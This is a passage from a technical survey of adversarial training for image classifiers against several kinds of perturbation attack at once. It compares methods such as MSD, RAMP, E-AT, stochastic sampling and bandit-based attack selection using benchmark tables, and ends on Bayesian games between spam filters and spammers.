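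Suppose such a filter's output is 10 × max(0, x − 0.3), where x is the pixel's value. The output is 0 for x up to 0.3, but 5 at x = 0.8. An ℓ1 attacker with a budget of 10 could raise a dozen black pixels to 0.8 and activate a dozen filters. An attack that follows gradients misses this because a slight change to a pixel at x = 0 has no effect on the output. The attack leaves the pixel unchanged, and the network appears robust.

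Attacks that use only the network's final answer don't have this problem. One kind starts from an image the network misclassifies and moves it towards the original while the answer stays wrong. Such attacks broke the ℓ∞-trained network in the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, where gradient attacks had mostly failed.

Training against all three norms didn't remove the threshold filters, because the training attacks also relied on gradients. The filters did protect against ℓ∞ attacks, but they lowered the training loss on ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks by making those attacks fail, without making the network robust in those norms. The network trained only against ℓ∞ had a lower loss under gradient-based ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks than the networks trained specifically against those attacks, although the specialized networks were actually much more robust.

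Mądry and colleagues based their evidence that PGD is hard to beat on ℓ∞ attacks, and these results show that it doesn't carry over to other norms, even on the same network. An operator who tests a filter against a union of attacks therefore needs at least one gradient-free attack for each norm. Tramèr and Boneh suggest training on such attacks as well, or extending methods that prove a network's robustness to several perturbation sets, but both options require a lot of computation.

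### Multi Steepest Descent

In "max" training, each attack runs on its own and the trainer compares only the final results. Maini and colleagues replaced the separate attacks with a single one, Multi Steepest Descent (MSD), which compares the norms at every step:

1. Start from the unaltered picture.
2. From the current perturbation, take one trial step for each norm, in the direction that raises the loss fastest for a step of that norm's chosen size. Project each result back into that norm's ball.
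3. Compute the loss at each of the resulting perturbations and keep the one with the highest loss.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, then train the network on the final perturbation.

Suppose a picture has three pixels, the gradient of the loss is (5, 3, −1), and the step sizes are 0.1 for ℓ∞ and 0.2 for ℓ2 and ℓ1. The ℓ∞ step changes every pixel by 0.1 and raises the loss by about 0.9. The ℓ1 step changes only the first pixel, by 0.2, and raises the loss by 1.0. The ℓ2 step follows the gradient and raises the loss by about 1.18, so MSD keeps the ℓ2 step. MSD then recomputes the gradient, and the next step may use a different norm.

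The projection keeps every perturbation inside at least one of the balls, so a single-method attacker could have made each one. If earlier ℓ1 steps have changed a pixel by 0.5 and MSD then tries a step in the ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.03, projection cuts that pixel's change to 0.03.

Danskin's theorem justifies training on the worst perturbation alone, because the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem requires the attack to find the true maximum, but attacks on neural networks only approximate it. The argument for MSD is therefore that a stronger attack during training gives the network a more accurate signal.

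Maini and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a common mid-sized image network. They ran a broad set of attacks, some gradient-free, on 1,000 pictures with ten random restarts.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ (0.03) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.3% | 50.7% | 57.3% | 16.0% | 15.6% |
| ℓ2 only | 90.2% | 28.3% | 61.6% | 46.6% | 27.5% |
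| "Max" | 81.0% | 44.9% | 61.7% | 39.4% | 34.9% |
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 42.5% | 65.0% | 54.0% | 40.6% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 48.0% | 64.3% | 53.0% | 47.0% |

The network trained only on ℓ∞ is 2.7 points better than the MSD network against an ℓ∞ attacker, but 37 points worse against an ℓ1 attacker. If those are the only two types of attacker, the ℓ∞ network has the lower expected loss only when the defender's prior puts more than about 93% on the ℓ∞ type.

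"Avg" beat "max" on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST "max" reached 42.1% and "avg" 34.9%, while MSD reached 58.4% with fewer threshold filters. Both older methods were also hard to tune on MNIST. "Max" exceeded 40% union accuracy with a tenth of the settings that Maini and colleagues tried, whereas MSD exceeded 50% with about four tenths of them. To get "avg" to work reasonably well, they had to train it with an ℓ1 radius of 12 instead of 10, which gave the ℓ1 attack more weight.

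If "max" is that sensitive to tuning, its poor CIFAR-10 result may be due more to the settings than to the method. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein retrained the same methods in 2022 on the same kind of network, with the same ℓ2 and ℓ1 radii and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 (about 0.031). "Max" reached 44.0% and MSD 43.9%, so MSD's 12-point lead disappeared. "Avg" stayed at about 40%. MSD still seems easier to train, but a well-tuned "max" appears to be just as good.

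### RAMP and the overlap between attacks

*RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) introduces a training loss meant to make different attacks succeed on the same pictures. Filter D had a low union risk because of this kind of overlap.

To find the two norms that conflict most, they first train a separate network against each norm, measure how well each network resists the attack it was trained on, and pick the two norms with the lowest scores. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, these are ℓ∞ and ℓ1. Training can then skip the ℓ2 attack because most ℓ2 perturbations lie within the region spanned by the other two balls.

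Each training step attacks every picture once with each norm in the pair and then looks only at the pictures that survived the ℓ∞ attack. For these pictures, the loss includes a penalty for any difference between the network's answers under the two attacks:

Σⱼ pⱼ log(pⱼ / qⱼ)

Here pⱼ is the probability that the network assigns to class j under the ℓ∞ attack, and qⱼ is the probability under the ℓ1 attack. Suppose there are two classes, and the network assigns the correct one a probability of 0.8 under ℓ∞ and 0.3 under ℓ1. The penalty is then 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. It would be zero if the ℓ1 probability were also 0.8. The full loss is the "max" loss plus λ times the average penalty, where the trainer chooses λ.

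RAMP also includes a step meant to recover some of the accuracy on unaltered pictures that is lost in adversarial training. In each round, it trains one copy of the network on clean pictures and another on attacked ones, then compares the two updates layer by layer. It adds part of the clean update to the adversarial one in layers where the two point in broadly the same direction, and drops the clean update where they conflict. The clean training took 6 seconds per pass through the data, compared with 78 seconds for ordinary adversarial training.

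The next table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch, at radii of 8/255, 0.5 and 12. The tests used AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, one of which needs no gradients. Jiang and Singh took the figures for the older methods from Croce and Hein.

| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Avg" | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1 ± 0.8% |
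| "Max" | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0 ± 0.7% |
| MSD | 81.1% | 44.9% | 65.9% | 49.5% | 43.9 ± 0.8% |
| RAMP, λ = 2 | 82.1% | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0 ± 0.2% |
| RAMP, λ = 5 | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6 ± 0.6% |

RAMP's best union accuracy is 0.6 points above that of "max", which is no more than the variation between training runs. Its advantage on unaltered pictures is clearer. With λ = 2, it is 1.7 points more accurate on them than "max" and matches its union accuracy. "Avg" is the most accurate on unaltered pictures and under ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks. It is the least accurate on the union because it loses accuracy under ℓ∞, the most damaging attack at these radii.

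Jiang and Singh report larger gains from fine-tuning, in which training starts from a network that already resists ℓ∞ attacks. On their largest CIFAR-10 network, which was also trained on extra data, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 53.3%, against 51.6% for a method that needs less computation and picks between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks at random. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, RAMP's best union accuracy was 29.1%, against 23.4% for the random method. RAMP gained 6 points there under ℓ1, the most damaging attack, and lost about 2 points under ℓ∞ and on clean pictures.

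However, the lower-compute method is a weak baseline, since it trailed "max" by 1.6 points on the ResNet-18 test. When Jiang and Singh fine-tuned a ResNet-18 with each of RAMP and "max" at two other sets of radii, RAMP led by only 0.1 and 0.3 points. The network and its training data appear to matter more than the training method. The lower-compute method's union accuracy was 45.1% on a smaller network without extra data and 51.6% on the largest network with it, a bigger difference than any between training methods on the same network.

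### How the radii decide the result

Tramèr and Boneh reported 61.1% for "max" on CIFAR-10, and Maini and colleagues reported 34.9% for the same strategy and dataset. But Maini and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius nearly twice as large, an ℓ1 radius about one and a half times as large, a third norm and a different network. Comparing the two figures therefore can't show whether training methods got better or worse between 2019 and 2020.

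Jiang and Singh provide a cleaner test, because they trained the same ResNet-18 with RAMP at three sets of radii and used AutoAttack each time:

| Radii (ℓ∞, ℓ2, ℓ1) | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255, 0.5, 12 | 73.3% | 64.9% | 59.1% | 59.1% |
| 8/255, 0.5, 12 | 45.5% | 66.6% | 48.4% | 44.0% |
| 8/255, 1.5, 12 | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |

The most damaging attack is ℓ1 in the top row, ℓ∞ in the middle row and ℓ2 in the bottom row. In the top and bottom rows, the union accuracy is almost exactly the accuracy under that one attack, so the other two attacks cause almost no additional errors. The union column at those radii is effectively a result for a single norm.

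Geometry explains part of the top row. A perturbation that changes each of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 values by at most 2/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 2/255 × √3,072, or about 0.43, which is below the ℓ2 radius of 0.5. Every allowed ℓ∞ attack is therefore also an allowed ℓ2 attack, so removing ℓ∞ from the list would leave the union unchanged.

The radii also affect which training method looks best. The method that picks between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ attacks never trains on ℓ2 attacks. This makes little difference at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, where its union accuracy is within two points of that of "max", but at a radius of 1.5 its union accuracy is 25.5%, ten points below "max". An operator who chose this method for its results at the usual radii would be poorly protected against a stronger ℓ2 attacker.

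*S2O* (March 2026) tests an addition to RAMP at the top and bottom sets of radii. The addition treats the network's weights as random variables and penalizes correlations between them, which in theory reduces the gap between robustness on training pictures and on new ones. Union accuracy rose from 59.1% to 59.9% where ℓ1 dominates, and from 37.1% to 37.5% where ℓ2 dominates. The comparison has no error margins, and RAMP's results at the usual radii varied by 0.2 to 0.6 points between runs, so the smaller gain could be chance. The experiments don't cover a case where several norms matter at once.

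Researchers could report results for a range of radii instead. An attack that searches for the smallest successful perturbation, as Szegedy and colleagues' did, gives a network's accuracy at every radius from a single search. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) is about combining such minimum-norm attacks for evaluation, and *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) aims for a defence that covers a continuous range of threat levels. But the photo site's operator still couldn't tell from these results which radii matter, because that depends on how much uploaders are willing to damage their own pictures, which no benchmark measures.

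### Averages reported as unions

Some papers, including *Generalist++*, report the average accuracy over attacks as the union accuracy. This can change a result even more than the radii can. Tramèr and Boneh published both measures. Their network trained only on rotations averaged 41.3% over ℓ∞ and rotation attacks, but its union accuracy was zero because the ℓ∞ attack succeeded on every picture. Their network trained only on ℓ∞ attacks averaged 44.9% over ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks, but its union accuracy was 16.4%.

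If a paper reports accuracy under each attack separately, and its "union" accuracy is higher than the lowest of these, then the "union" figure must be some other measure.

### Combining specialists in one classifier

All the methods so far train one set of parameters to resist every attack. *Robust CurveMoE* (August 2026) instead builds a mixture of experts, a network with several versions of some layers and a small component, called a router, that picks one version for each input.

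Training a full network for every expert would be expensive, so the method trains only two, one against ℓ1 and one against ℓ∞. It then joins their parameters, θ₁ and θ₂, with a curve:

(1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂

Each value of t between 0 and 1 gives a complete network. Training adjusts only ω, using MSD to find the worst attack, so that networks all along the curve have low loss. Networks near each end keep most of the robustness of the specialist at that end, and some in between resist ℓ2 attacks better. The method picks four networks from the curve, the best on clean images and the best under each norm, and copies only their three most sensitive layers into the mixture. The experts share all the other layers. A final round of training adjusts the experts and the routers together.

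The comparison covers two older methods, MSD and ERMC. ERMC takes a single network from a similar curve. The CIFAR-100 tests used the usual CIFAR radii. The tests on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, used a small transformer and radii of 4/255, 2 and 75.

| Union accuracy | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSD | 15.21 ± 0.45% | 35.84 ± 0.26% |
| ERMC | 15.86 ± 0.38% | 37.52 ± 0.96% |
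| Robust CurveMoE | 18.23 ± 0.67% | 39.65 ± 0.54% |

The gains were larger than the variation between runs, and the mixture also did better on clean pictures and under each norm separately. Making expert versions of five layers instead of three raised union accuracy further, to 19.45% and 42.93%. The comparison doesn't include RAMP or "max", so it can't show that the mixture is better than either.

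A router also gives the attacker a new target. An uploader can look for a faint change that sends the picture to the ℓ1 expert, which is weaker against faint changes, and makes that expert misclassify it. *Robust CurveMoE* tests this attack on a CIFAR-100 classifier, which was right 19.71% of the time under the standard ℓ∞ attack and 14.58% of the time under the attack aimed at the ℓ1 expert.

That perturbation stays inside the ℓ∞ ball, so it belongs to the union. If 14.58% is the accuracy of the whole classifier, then its true union accuracy is at most 14.58%, which is below the scores of both older methods. Those methods might also lose accuracy to an attack designed for them, so the ranking remains uncertain. On ImageNet-100, the same attack left an accuracy of 38.18%, which is still above the scores of both older methods.

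The choice of experts affected accuracy much more under this targeted attack than under the standard ones. By default, the method accepts a network from the curve only if its accuracy under its worst norm is within 2 points of the best available. Relaxing the limit to 10 points raised ImageNet-100 accuracy under the standard ℓ∞ attack from 41.96% to 47.53%, but reduced it from 38.18% to 15.67% under the targeted one. An operator who tuned the system with standard attacks alone would therefore have chosen the far weaker version. The threshold filters on MNIST also improved the measured score while worsening a real weakness.

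### Attacks absent from training

Uploaders may also use attacks that aren't on the list, and training against one norm gives limited protection against others. Tramèr and Boneh cite a 2019 study by Daniel Kang and colleagues, who trained ImageNet networks against ℓ∞, ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacks and found that networks trained against one type were not robust to the others.

Training against one type of attack can also protect against others, but unevenly. In Maini and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, the network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks was right 57.3% of the time under ℓ2 attack, close to the 61.6% of the network trained against ℓ2 attacks. Under ℓ1 attack, it was right only 16.0% of the time. How well robustness transfers therefore depends on the pair of attacks and their radii.

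Jiang and Singh tested whether training on several norms helps against changes that no norm ball describes well. They used CIFAR-10 and six attacks that none of their networks had trained on. One was an ℓ0 attack, which limits the number of pixels changed. The others added adversarially chosen fog, snow or striped texture (Gabor noise), warped the picture, or altered its JPEG encoding. Each column of the table shows one kind of training, and all the networks have the same architecture.

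| Attack | ℓ1 only | ℓ2 only | ℓ∞ only | "Max" | RAMP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 79.0% | 67.5% | 55.5% | 56.2% | 55.5% |
| Fog | 41.4% | 48.7% | 44.7% | 42.9% | 40.5% |
| Snow | 22.9% | 26.1% | 32.9% | 35.4% | 40.2% |
| Gabor | 40.5% | 44.1% | 53.8% | 49.8% | 52.9% |
| Warping | 48.9% | 53.2% | 56.6% | 57.8% | 60.3% |
| JPEG | 48.4% | 45.4% | 33.4% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| Average | 46.9% | 47.5% | 46.2% | 49.6% | 50.9% |
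| Union of six | 12.8% | 16.2% | 19.1% | 24.4% | 26.1% |

Training on several norms raised accuracy against the union of the six attacks more than it raised average accuracy. The RAMP network classified 26.1% of pictures correctly under all six, 7 points more than the best single-norm network, while its average was about 3 points higher than the single-norm networks' averages. The improvement came mainly from the attacks on which single-norm networks did worst, such as snow. An uploader who could use all six attacks would still fool the RAMP network on about three pictures in four.

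Jiang and Singh also tested a network designed to cope with common corruptions such as blur, which nobody chooses in order to fool the classifier. It classified 91.1% of corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 75.5% for RAMP, but its accuracy under the union of the six attacks was zero. An operator therefore can't treat a filter's performance on blurred or badly compressed uploads as evidence that it will withstand an attacker.

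Union training also did worse against some of the new attacks. The network trained only on ℓ1 was right 79.0% of the time under the ℓ0 attack, 23 points more than either "max" or RAMP. Uploaders who change only a few pixels are close to the attackers that ℓ0 describes. If the operator has good reason to think nearly all attackers are like this, training on ℓ1 alone would be the better choice here, even though that network has the lowest union accuracy in the table.

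## Experiments that sample attack types or learn their weights

An operator who expects mostly few-pixel uploaders doesn't have to choose between training on ℓ1 alone and treating every attack alike. The trainer can give each attack a weight. With weights pᵢ that add up to 1, the objective is

min over θ of Σᵢ pᵢ E[ Lᵢ(θ) ]

where Lᵢ(θ) is the loss on a picture after the most damaging change in Sᵢ. This is the prior-weighted risk, with the training loss in place of the error rate. "Avg" is the case of an even prior, with a weight of 1/K for each of K attacks.

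A trainer can pursue the same objective by drawing one attack type for each batch, with probability pᵢ, and running only that attack. If the losses on a batch are 2.0 under the faint attack and 0.5 under the few-pixel attack, a fair draw between them averages 1.25, the same as "avg". The gradients that update the network also have the same average. Each update is noisier, but the noise tends to cancel over many batches, and the trainer runs one attack per batch instead of K.

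### Drawing attacks with fixed probabilities

Madaan, Shin and Hwang (2020), in *Learning to Generate Noise for Multi-Attack Robustness*, named this method stochastic adversarial training (SAT). They choose an ℓ∞, ℓ2 or ℓ1 attack with equal probability for each batch, and describe SAT as a drastic simplification of the average strategy. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of digits photographed in street scenes.

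| Training | CIFAR-10: union | CIFAR-10: hours | SVHN: union | SVHN: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 35.0 ± 0.5% | 5.5 | 26.2 ± 0.8% | 7.6 |
| "Avg" | 34.1 ± 0.1% | 16.9 | 20.4 ± 2.7% | 24.1 |
| "Max" | 39.7 ± 0.5% | 16.3 | 28.8 ± 0.2% | 22.7 |

Training on CIFAR-10 took 4.5 hours against ℓ∞ attacks alone, 8.1 hours against ℓ1 and 3.7 hours against ℓ2. As the method implies, SAT took about the mean of these times, and "avg" took about their sum.

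On CIFAR-10, SAT and "avg" reach nearly the same union accuracy, as expected of two versions of the same objective. Their shared objective does not explain SAT's lead of almost 6 points on SVHN. Madaan and colleagues argue that random draws keep a network from overfitting to one type of attack, though the "avg" results on SVHN also varied a lot between runs. "Max", which minimises the union loss, has higher union accuracy than both.

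To close that gap, Madaan and colleagues added a penalty for giving different answers to the clean, attacked and noisy versions of a picture, much as RAMP penalises different answers under two attacks. This raised CIFAR-10 union accuracy from 35.0% to 40.6%. Adding a second network that learns which noise to add brought it to 41.4%, in 8.4 hours. *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning* (Croce and Hein, 2022) later compared the methods with a larger ℓ1 radius and did not find the same gain. Plain SAT reached 45.7% and the full method 43.3%, although they were trained with different attacks.

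### Adjusting the probabilities to the errors

Croce and Hein also developed E-AT, the low-compute method that Jiang and Singh compared with RAMP. E-AT changes SAT by leaving out the ℓ2 attack and adjusting the probabilities of the other two.

E-AT leaves out ℓ2 for the same reason as RAMP. At the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the union of the ℓ∞ and ℓ1 balls contains an ℓ2 ball of radius only about 0.22. But a linear classifier that withstands both balls also withstands weighted averages of perturbations from the two, which raises the radius to about 0.62, above the ℓ2 attacker's 0.5. Networks aren't linear, but the calculation is a fair guide to when E-AT fails. It fits Jiang and Singh's finding that E-AT did badly at an ℓ2 radius of 1.5. On MNIST, the calculation gives a radius of 1.7, below the test radius of 2, and E-AT's accuracy under ℓ2 attack was 56.4%, compared with 65.7% for SAT.

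For each batch, E-AT picks ℓ1 with probability

e₁ / (e₁ + e∞)

and otherwise picks ℓ∞. Here e₁ and e∞ are running averages of the network's error rates on the training batches that received each attack, so the rule needs no extra attacks. The averages start afresh with each pass through the data.

Croce and Hein used E-AT mainly to fine-tune networks that already resisted one norm. One ResNet-18 trained on ℓ∞ had 48.1% accuracy under ℓ∞ attack and 7.7% under ℓ1. At those error rates, the rule would assign ℓ1 to 92.3/(92.3 + 51.9), or 64%, of batches. After three passes of fine-tuning, the accuracies were 44.3% and 48.7%, and union accuracy had risen from 7.7% to 42.2%. The rule would then assign ℓ1 to 48% of batches. These shares are based on test errors, but E-AT uses training errors, which would give somewhat different numbers.

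The next table compares networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, using either a ResNet-18 or the larger WideResNet. Times are in seconds per pass through the data.

| Training | ResNet-18: union | Time | WideResNet: union | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 40.4 ± 0.7% | 161 | 45.7 ± 0.6% | 925 |
| "Avg" | 40.1 ± 0.8% | 479 | 45.1 ± 1.1% | 2,771 |
| "Max" | 44.0 ± 0.7% | 466 | 47.4 ± 0.8% | 2,479 |
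| E-AT, equal probabilities | 42.4 ± 0.6% | 163 | 45.1 ± 0.7% | 939 |
| E-AT | 42.4 ± 0.7% | 160 | 46.4 ± 0.3% | 921 |

SAT again matches "avg" with a third of the training computation. E-AT comes within 1.6 points of "max" on one network and 1.0 on the other, also with about a third of the computation. The comparison slightly favours SAT and E-AT because they used a newer attack in training than "avg" and "max" did.

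Adjusting the probabilities made no difference on the ResNet-18 and added 1.3 points on the WideResNet. Leaving out ℓ2 added 2 points on the ResNet-18 but none on the WideResNet. It's therefore hard to say which change makes E-AT work.

The adjustment may do so little partly because the rule is mild. With error rates of 60% and 50%, it gives the more damaging attack 55% of the batches, whereas a defender minimising the worst-type risk would put all the weight on that attack until the two error rates were equal.

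### Learning the weights

The method of Wang and colleagues runs every attack and learns how much weight to give each. Their penalty, with strength γ, moves the objective from the worst attack (γ near 0) to the equal-weight average (large γ). Each training step updates the network on the weighted loss. The algorithm then alternates several small steps on the perturbations and on the weights, where a step on the weights is

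w ← P( w + β[F − γ(w − 1/K)] )

F is the list of losses under the K attacks and β is the step size. P is a projection that replaces the result with the nearest set of non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Suppose there are three attacks, with γ = 3 and β = 0.1:

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 | Attack 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, F | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.5 |
| Old weight, w | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Penalty term, γ(w − 1/3) | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
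| Loss minus penalty term | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Weight before projection | 0.65 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| New weight | 0.53 | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The weights before projection add up to 1.36, so the projection subtracts 0.12 from each. If that made a weight negative, the projection would set it to zero and subtract more from the others. Attack 1 has the highest loss, and some of attack 3's weight moves to it.

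If the losses stayed the same, the weights would settle at 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 after repeated steps. With γ = 30, they would settle at 0.36, 0.33 and 0.31, close to "avg". For any γ up to 0.9, attack 1 would end up with all the weight, as in "max". In training, the losses change because the network improves most against the attacks with the most weight.

The algorithm needs a gradient for every attack at every step, so the computation it requires grows with the number of attacks, as it does for "avg" and "max". Wang and colleagues tested it on MNIST with ℓ∞ attacks of radius 0.2 and ℓ2 attacks of radius 2. On a simple network, accuracy under the stronger of the two attacks was 73.4% with learned weights and 72.2% with "avg". On a small convolutional network, it was 84.8% and 84.3%. When they added a term that makes the directions of the two attacks differ more, learned weights beat "avg" by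 less than 0.2 points on both networks.

These are small gains on an easy dataset, and the main comparison includes no network trained with plain "max". The experiment therefore doesn't show whether an intermediate γ is better than training on the worst attack. Wang and colleagues do report that training converged faster with learned weights than with "avg".

### Choosing attacks with a bandit algorithm

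The computation needed to run every attack matters more when the list is long. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization*, fine-tuned networks against 21 attacks, including the three norms, fog, snow, blur and JPEG changes. They treated the choice of attack as a multi-armed bandit problem. In the textbook version, a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts and must balance trying each machine against playing the one that has paid best so far. Here each attack is a machine, and the reward is the improvement in robustness from training on it.

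Their method, Calibrated Adversarial Sampling (CAS), runs one attack per batch and estimates its reward R from two quantities:

- how fast the logarithm of the loss under that attack has been falling over its most recent uses;
- how much the attack seems to have helped or harmed robustness to the others.

To estimate the effect on other attacks, the method roughly divides credit according to each attack's share of the training steps. Suppose the loss under blur falls from 1.5 to 1.2 between two uses of blur, and four of the ten training steps in between used snow. Snow gets 0.4 × log(1.5/1.2), or about 0.09, multiplied by a weight that the user sets for blur. If the loss under blur had risen, snow would have lost credit in the same way.

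CAS then gives attack v the score

exp(αRᵥ) + √(2 log N / Nᵥ)

where N is the number of draws so far, Nᵥ is the number that picked v, and α sets how much the rewards matter. The square root favours neglected attacks. After 1,000 draws, an attack with zero reward scores about 1.37 if CAS has picked it 100 times and 2.18 if it has picked it ten times. The probability of drawing an attack is proportional to its score times the user's weight for it.

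The table gives average accuracy under the 21 attacks, using the same user-set weights. PCGrad computes the gradients for all attacks and removes the parts that conflict.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN | Mean time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 51.4 ± 0.4% | 27.5 ± 0.5% | 55.9 ± 0.7% | 2,387 |
| E-AT | 51.5 ± 0.3% | 27.6 ± 0.5% | 56.3 ± 0.7% | 2,391 |
| "Avg" | 51.5 ± 0.2% | 27.4 ± 0.3% | 56.3 ± 0.4% | 47,241 |
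| PCGrad | 52.1 ± 0.2% | 28.1 ± 0.2% | 57.6 ± 0.4% | 47,824 |
| CAS | 51.8 ± 0.4% | 28.0 ± 0.4% | 57.8 ± 0.7% | 2,408 |

With 21 attacks, "avg" takes about 20 times as long as SAT and is no more accurate on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which is the strongest evidence for sampling. The evidence for the bandit algorithm is weaker. CAS beats SAT by about 2 points on SVHN, but by less than half a point on the other two datasets, about as much as results vary between runs. On CIFAR-10, reducing α from 10 to 1, which makes the rewards matter much less, lowered accuracy by only 0.1 points.

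The comparison includes neither "max" nor union accuracy, so it says little about an uploader who can use all 21 attacks.

### What the learned weights measure

The learned weights can depend only on the network, the pictures, and the attacks and radii that the trainer has chosen, because the trainer's own program makes every attack. None of these methods uses any record of real attacks, so the weights don't estimate who will attack, even though they add up to 1 like probabilities.

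In Croce and Hein's fine-tuning tests, the E-AT rule splits batches between the same attacks differently depending on the starting network. When fine-tuning starts from the network trained on ℓ∞, the rule gives the ℓ∞ attack 36% of the batches. Another network, trained on ℓ1, was right 22.0% of the time under ℓ∞ attack and 60.3% under ℓ1, so the rule gives the ℓ∞ attack 66% of the batches.

The learned weights also depend on the attack radii. Wang and colleagues kept the ℓ∞ radius at 0.2 and trained with ℓ2 radii from 0.2 to 5.6. The weight on ℓ2 rose with its radius, because a larger radius makes the attack stronger. They interpret the weights as measures of each attack's importance or difficulty, and make no claim about how often it occurs.

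"Max" training implicitly weights each attack type by how often it gives the highest loss on a picture. Croce and Hein counted this during training and found that ℓ∞ gave the highest loss three to four times as often as ℓ1, while ℓ2 almost never did. An operator who used those counts to forecast attacks would expect almost none from ℓ2 attackers.

The mistake could lead an operator to choose a much worse filter. Suppose 90% of the photo site's uploaders have only the faint method and 10% have only the few-pixel method. The operator rightly installs filter A, which has error rates of 10% and 60% and an expected loss of 15%. The E-AT rule, applied to A, puts 60/70, or 86%, of the weight on the few-pixel attack. If the operator took that for the share of few-pixel uploaders, filter B would look best, with an expected loss of 20%, but its expected loss with the site's real mix of uploaders would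 be 46.5%.

The weights are still useful for a defender who wants to prepare for the worst case. If all pictures share the same weights, repeatedly moving weight to the attack with the highest loss is a way to search for a least favourable prior. E-AT does this only partially, since it puts all the weight on one attack only if the network makes no errors under the other. In Wang and colleagues' objective, each picture has its own weights, so a small γ leads to the union attacker rather than a least favourable prior.

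CAS gives high rewards to attacks on which training is making progress. An attack that defeats the network on nearly every picture can therefore have a low reward if training isn't helping, so the weights CAS learns don't reliably show where the network is weak.

### Using an estimate of attack frequency

A defender who has estimated how common each attacker is would need to change little. In SAT, the trainer would draw attack type i with its estimated probability pᵢ instead of 1/K. With the 90/10 population, the trainer would use the few-pixel attack in about one batch in ten.

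In Wang and colleagues' method, p would replace 1/K in the penalty. If the same three attacks make up 10%, 20% and 70% of real attacks, the penalty terms become 1.2, 0.3 and −1.5, and the same step gives new weights of 0.46, 0.26 and 0.28. Attack 3 now gains weight, from 0.20 to 0.28, although it has the lowest loss. A large γ would train the network for the estimated mix of attacks, and a small γ would still train it for the worst attack. A defender who only partly trusts p could choose an intermediate γ, because γ would control how far the weights can depart from p.

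Such an estimate could set the user's weights in CAS, which Wang, Wei and colleagues set by assumption. On the two CIFAR datasets, they give each norm attack six times the weight of each non-norm attack, to simulate attackers who can manipulate pixels precisely. On SVHN, they give snow, blur and fog the larger weight, to simulate driving. But CAS multiplies the weights by its scores, so it doesn't train for the attacker population that the weights describe. If one attack has a weight of 6 and another has a weight of 1 but twice the score, CAS draws them in the ratio 3 to 1 rather than 6 to 1.

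A trainer can correct for this by multiplying the loss on each batch by pᵢ/πᵢ, where πᵢ is the probability that the algorithm draws attack i. Suppose the algorithm draws two attacks equally often but the defender believes the split is 90/10. The losses are then multiplied by 1.8 and 0.2, and the average update equals the one for a 90/10 population. The trainer can therefore sample some attacks more often without changing the objective, although large multipliers would make training noisier.

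The estimate should be of how common each type of attacker is, and a type can have more than one method. Suppose half of the uploaders have only the faint method, 20% have only the few-pixel method and 30% have both. The trainer draws one type for each batch, in these proportions. If it draws the type with both methods, it runs both attacks, as "max" does. This takes 1.3 attacks per batch on average, compared with 2 for "max". If every uploader had both methods, the procedure would be the same as "max".

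## Experiments with a prior over attackers' goals and abilities

A defender who trains against a mix of attacks still assumes that every attacker wants the filter to be wrong as often as possible. Other researchers have tested defenders who don't know what attackers want, how much they will pay to get it, or which attacks they can carry out. These experiments mostly concern spam and computer security, where an attacker's goal is rarely the exact opposite of the defender's.

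### Spammers with private costs

Großhans and colleagues proposed Bayesian regression games in 2013 to model a spammer whose priorities the filter's designer doesn't know. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games* (Guo, Jordan and Lin, 2021) extended the theory and tested it on real email.

The filter gives each email a score x·w, where x lists features such as word frequencies and w is the filter's weights. The designer wants the score to be close to the label y, which is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate email. The spammer changes the features from x to x̄ to bring the score close to a target z. In the version with squared costs, each side minimises its own total:

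- designer: Σᵢ aᵢ(x̄ᵢ·w − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²
- spammer: Σᵢ cᵢ(x̄ᵢ·w − zᵢ)² + ‖X̄ − X‖²

The last term penalizes the spammer for altering the emails, and is the sum of the squared changes to all the features. The weight cᵢ measures how much the spammer cares about email i. Only the spammer knows these weights, and the designer has a prior over them.

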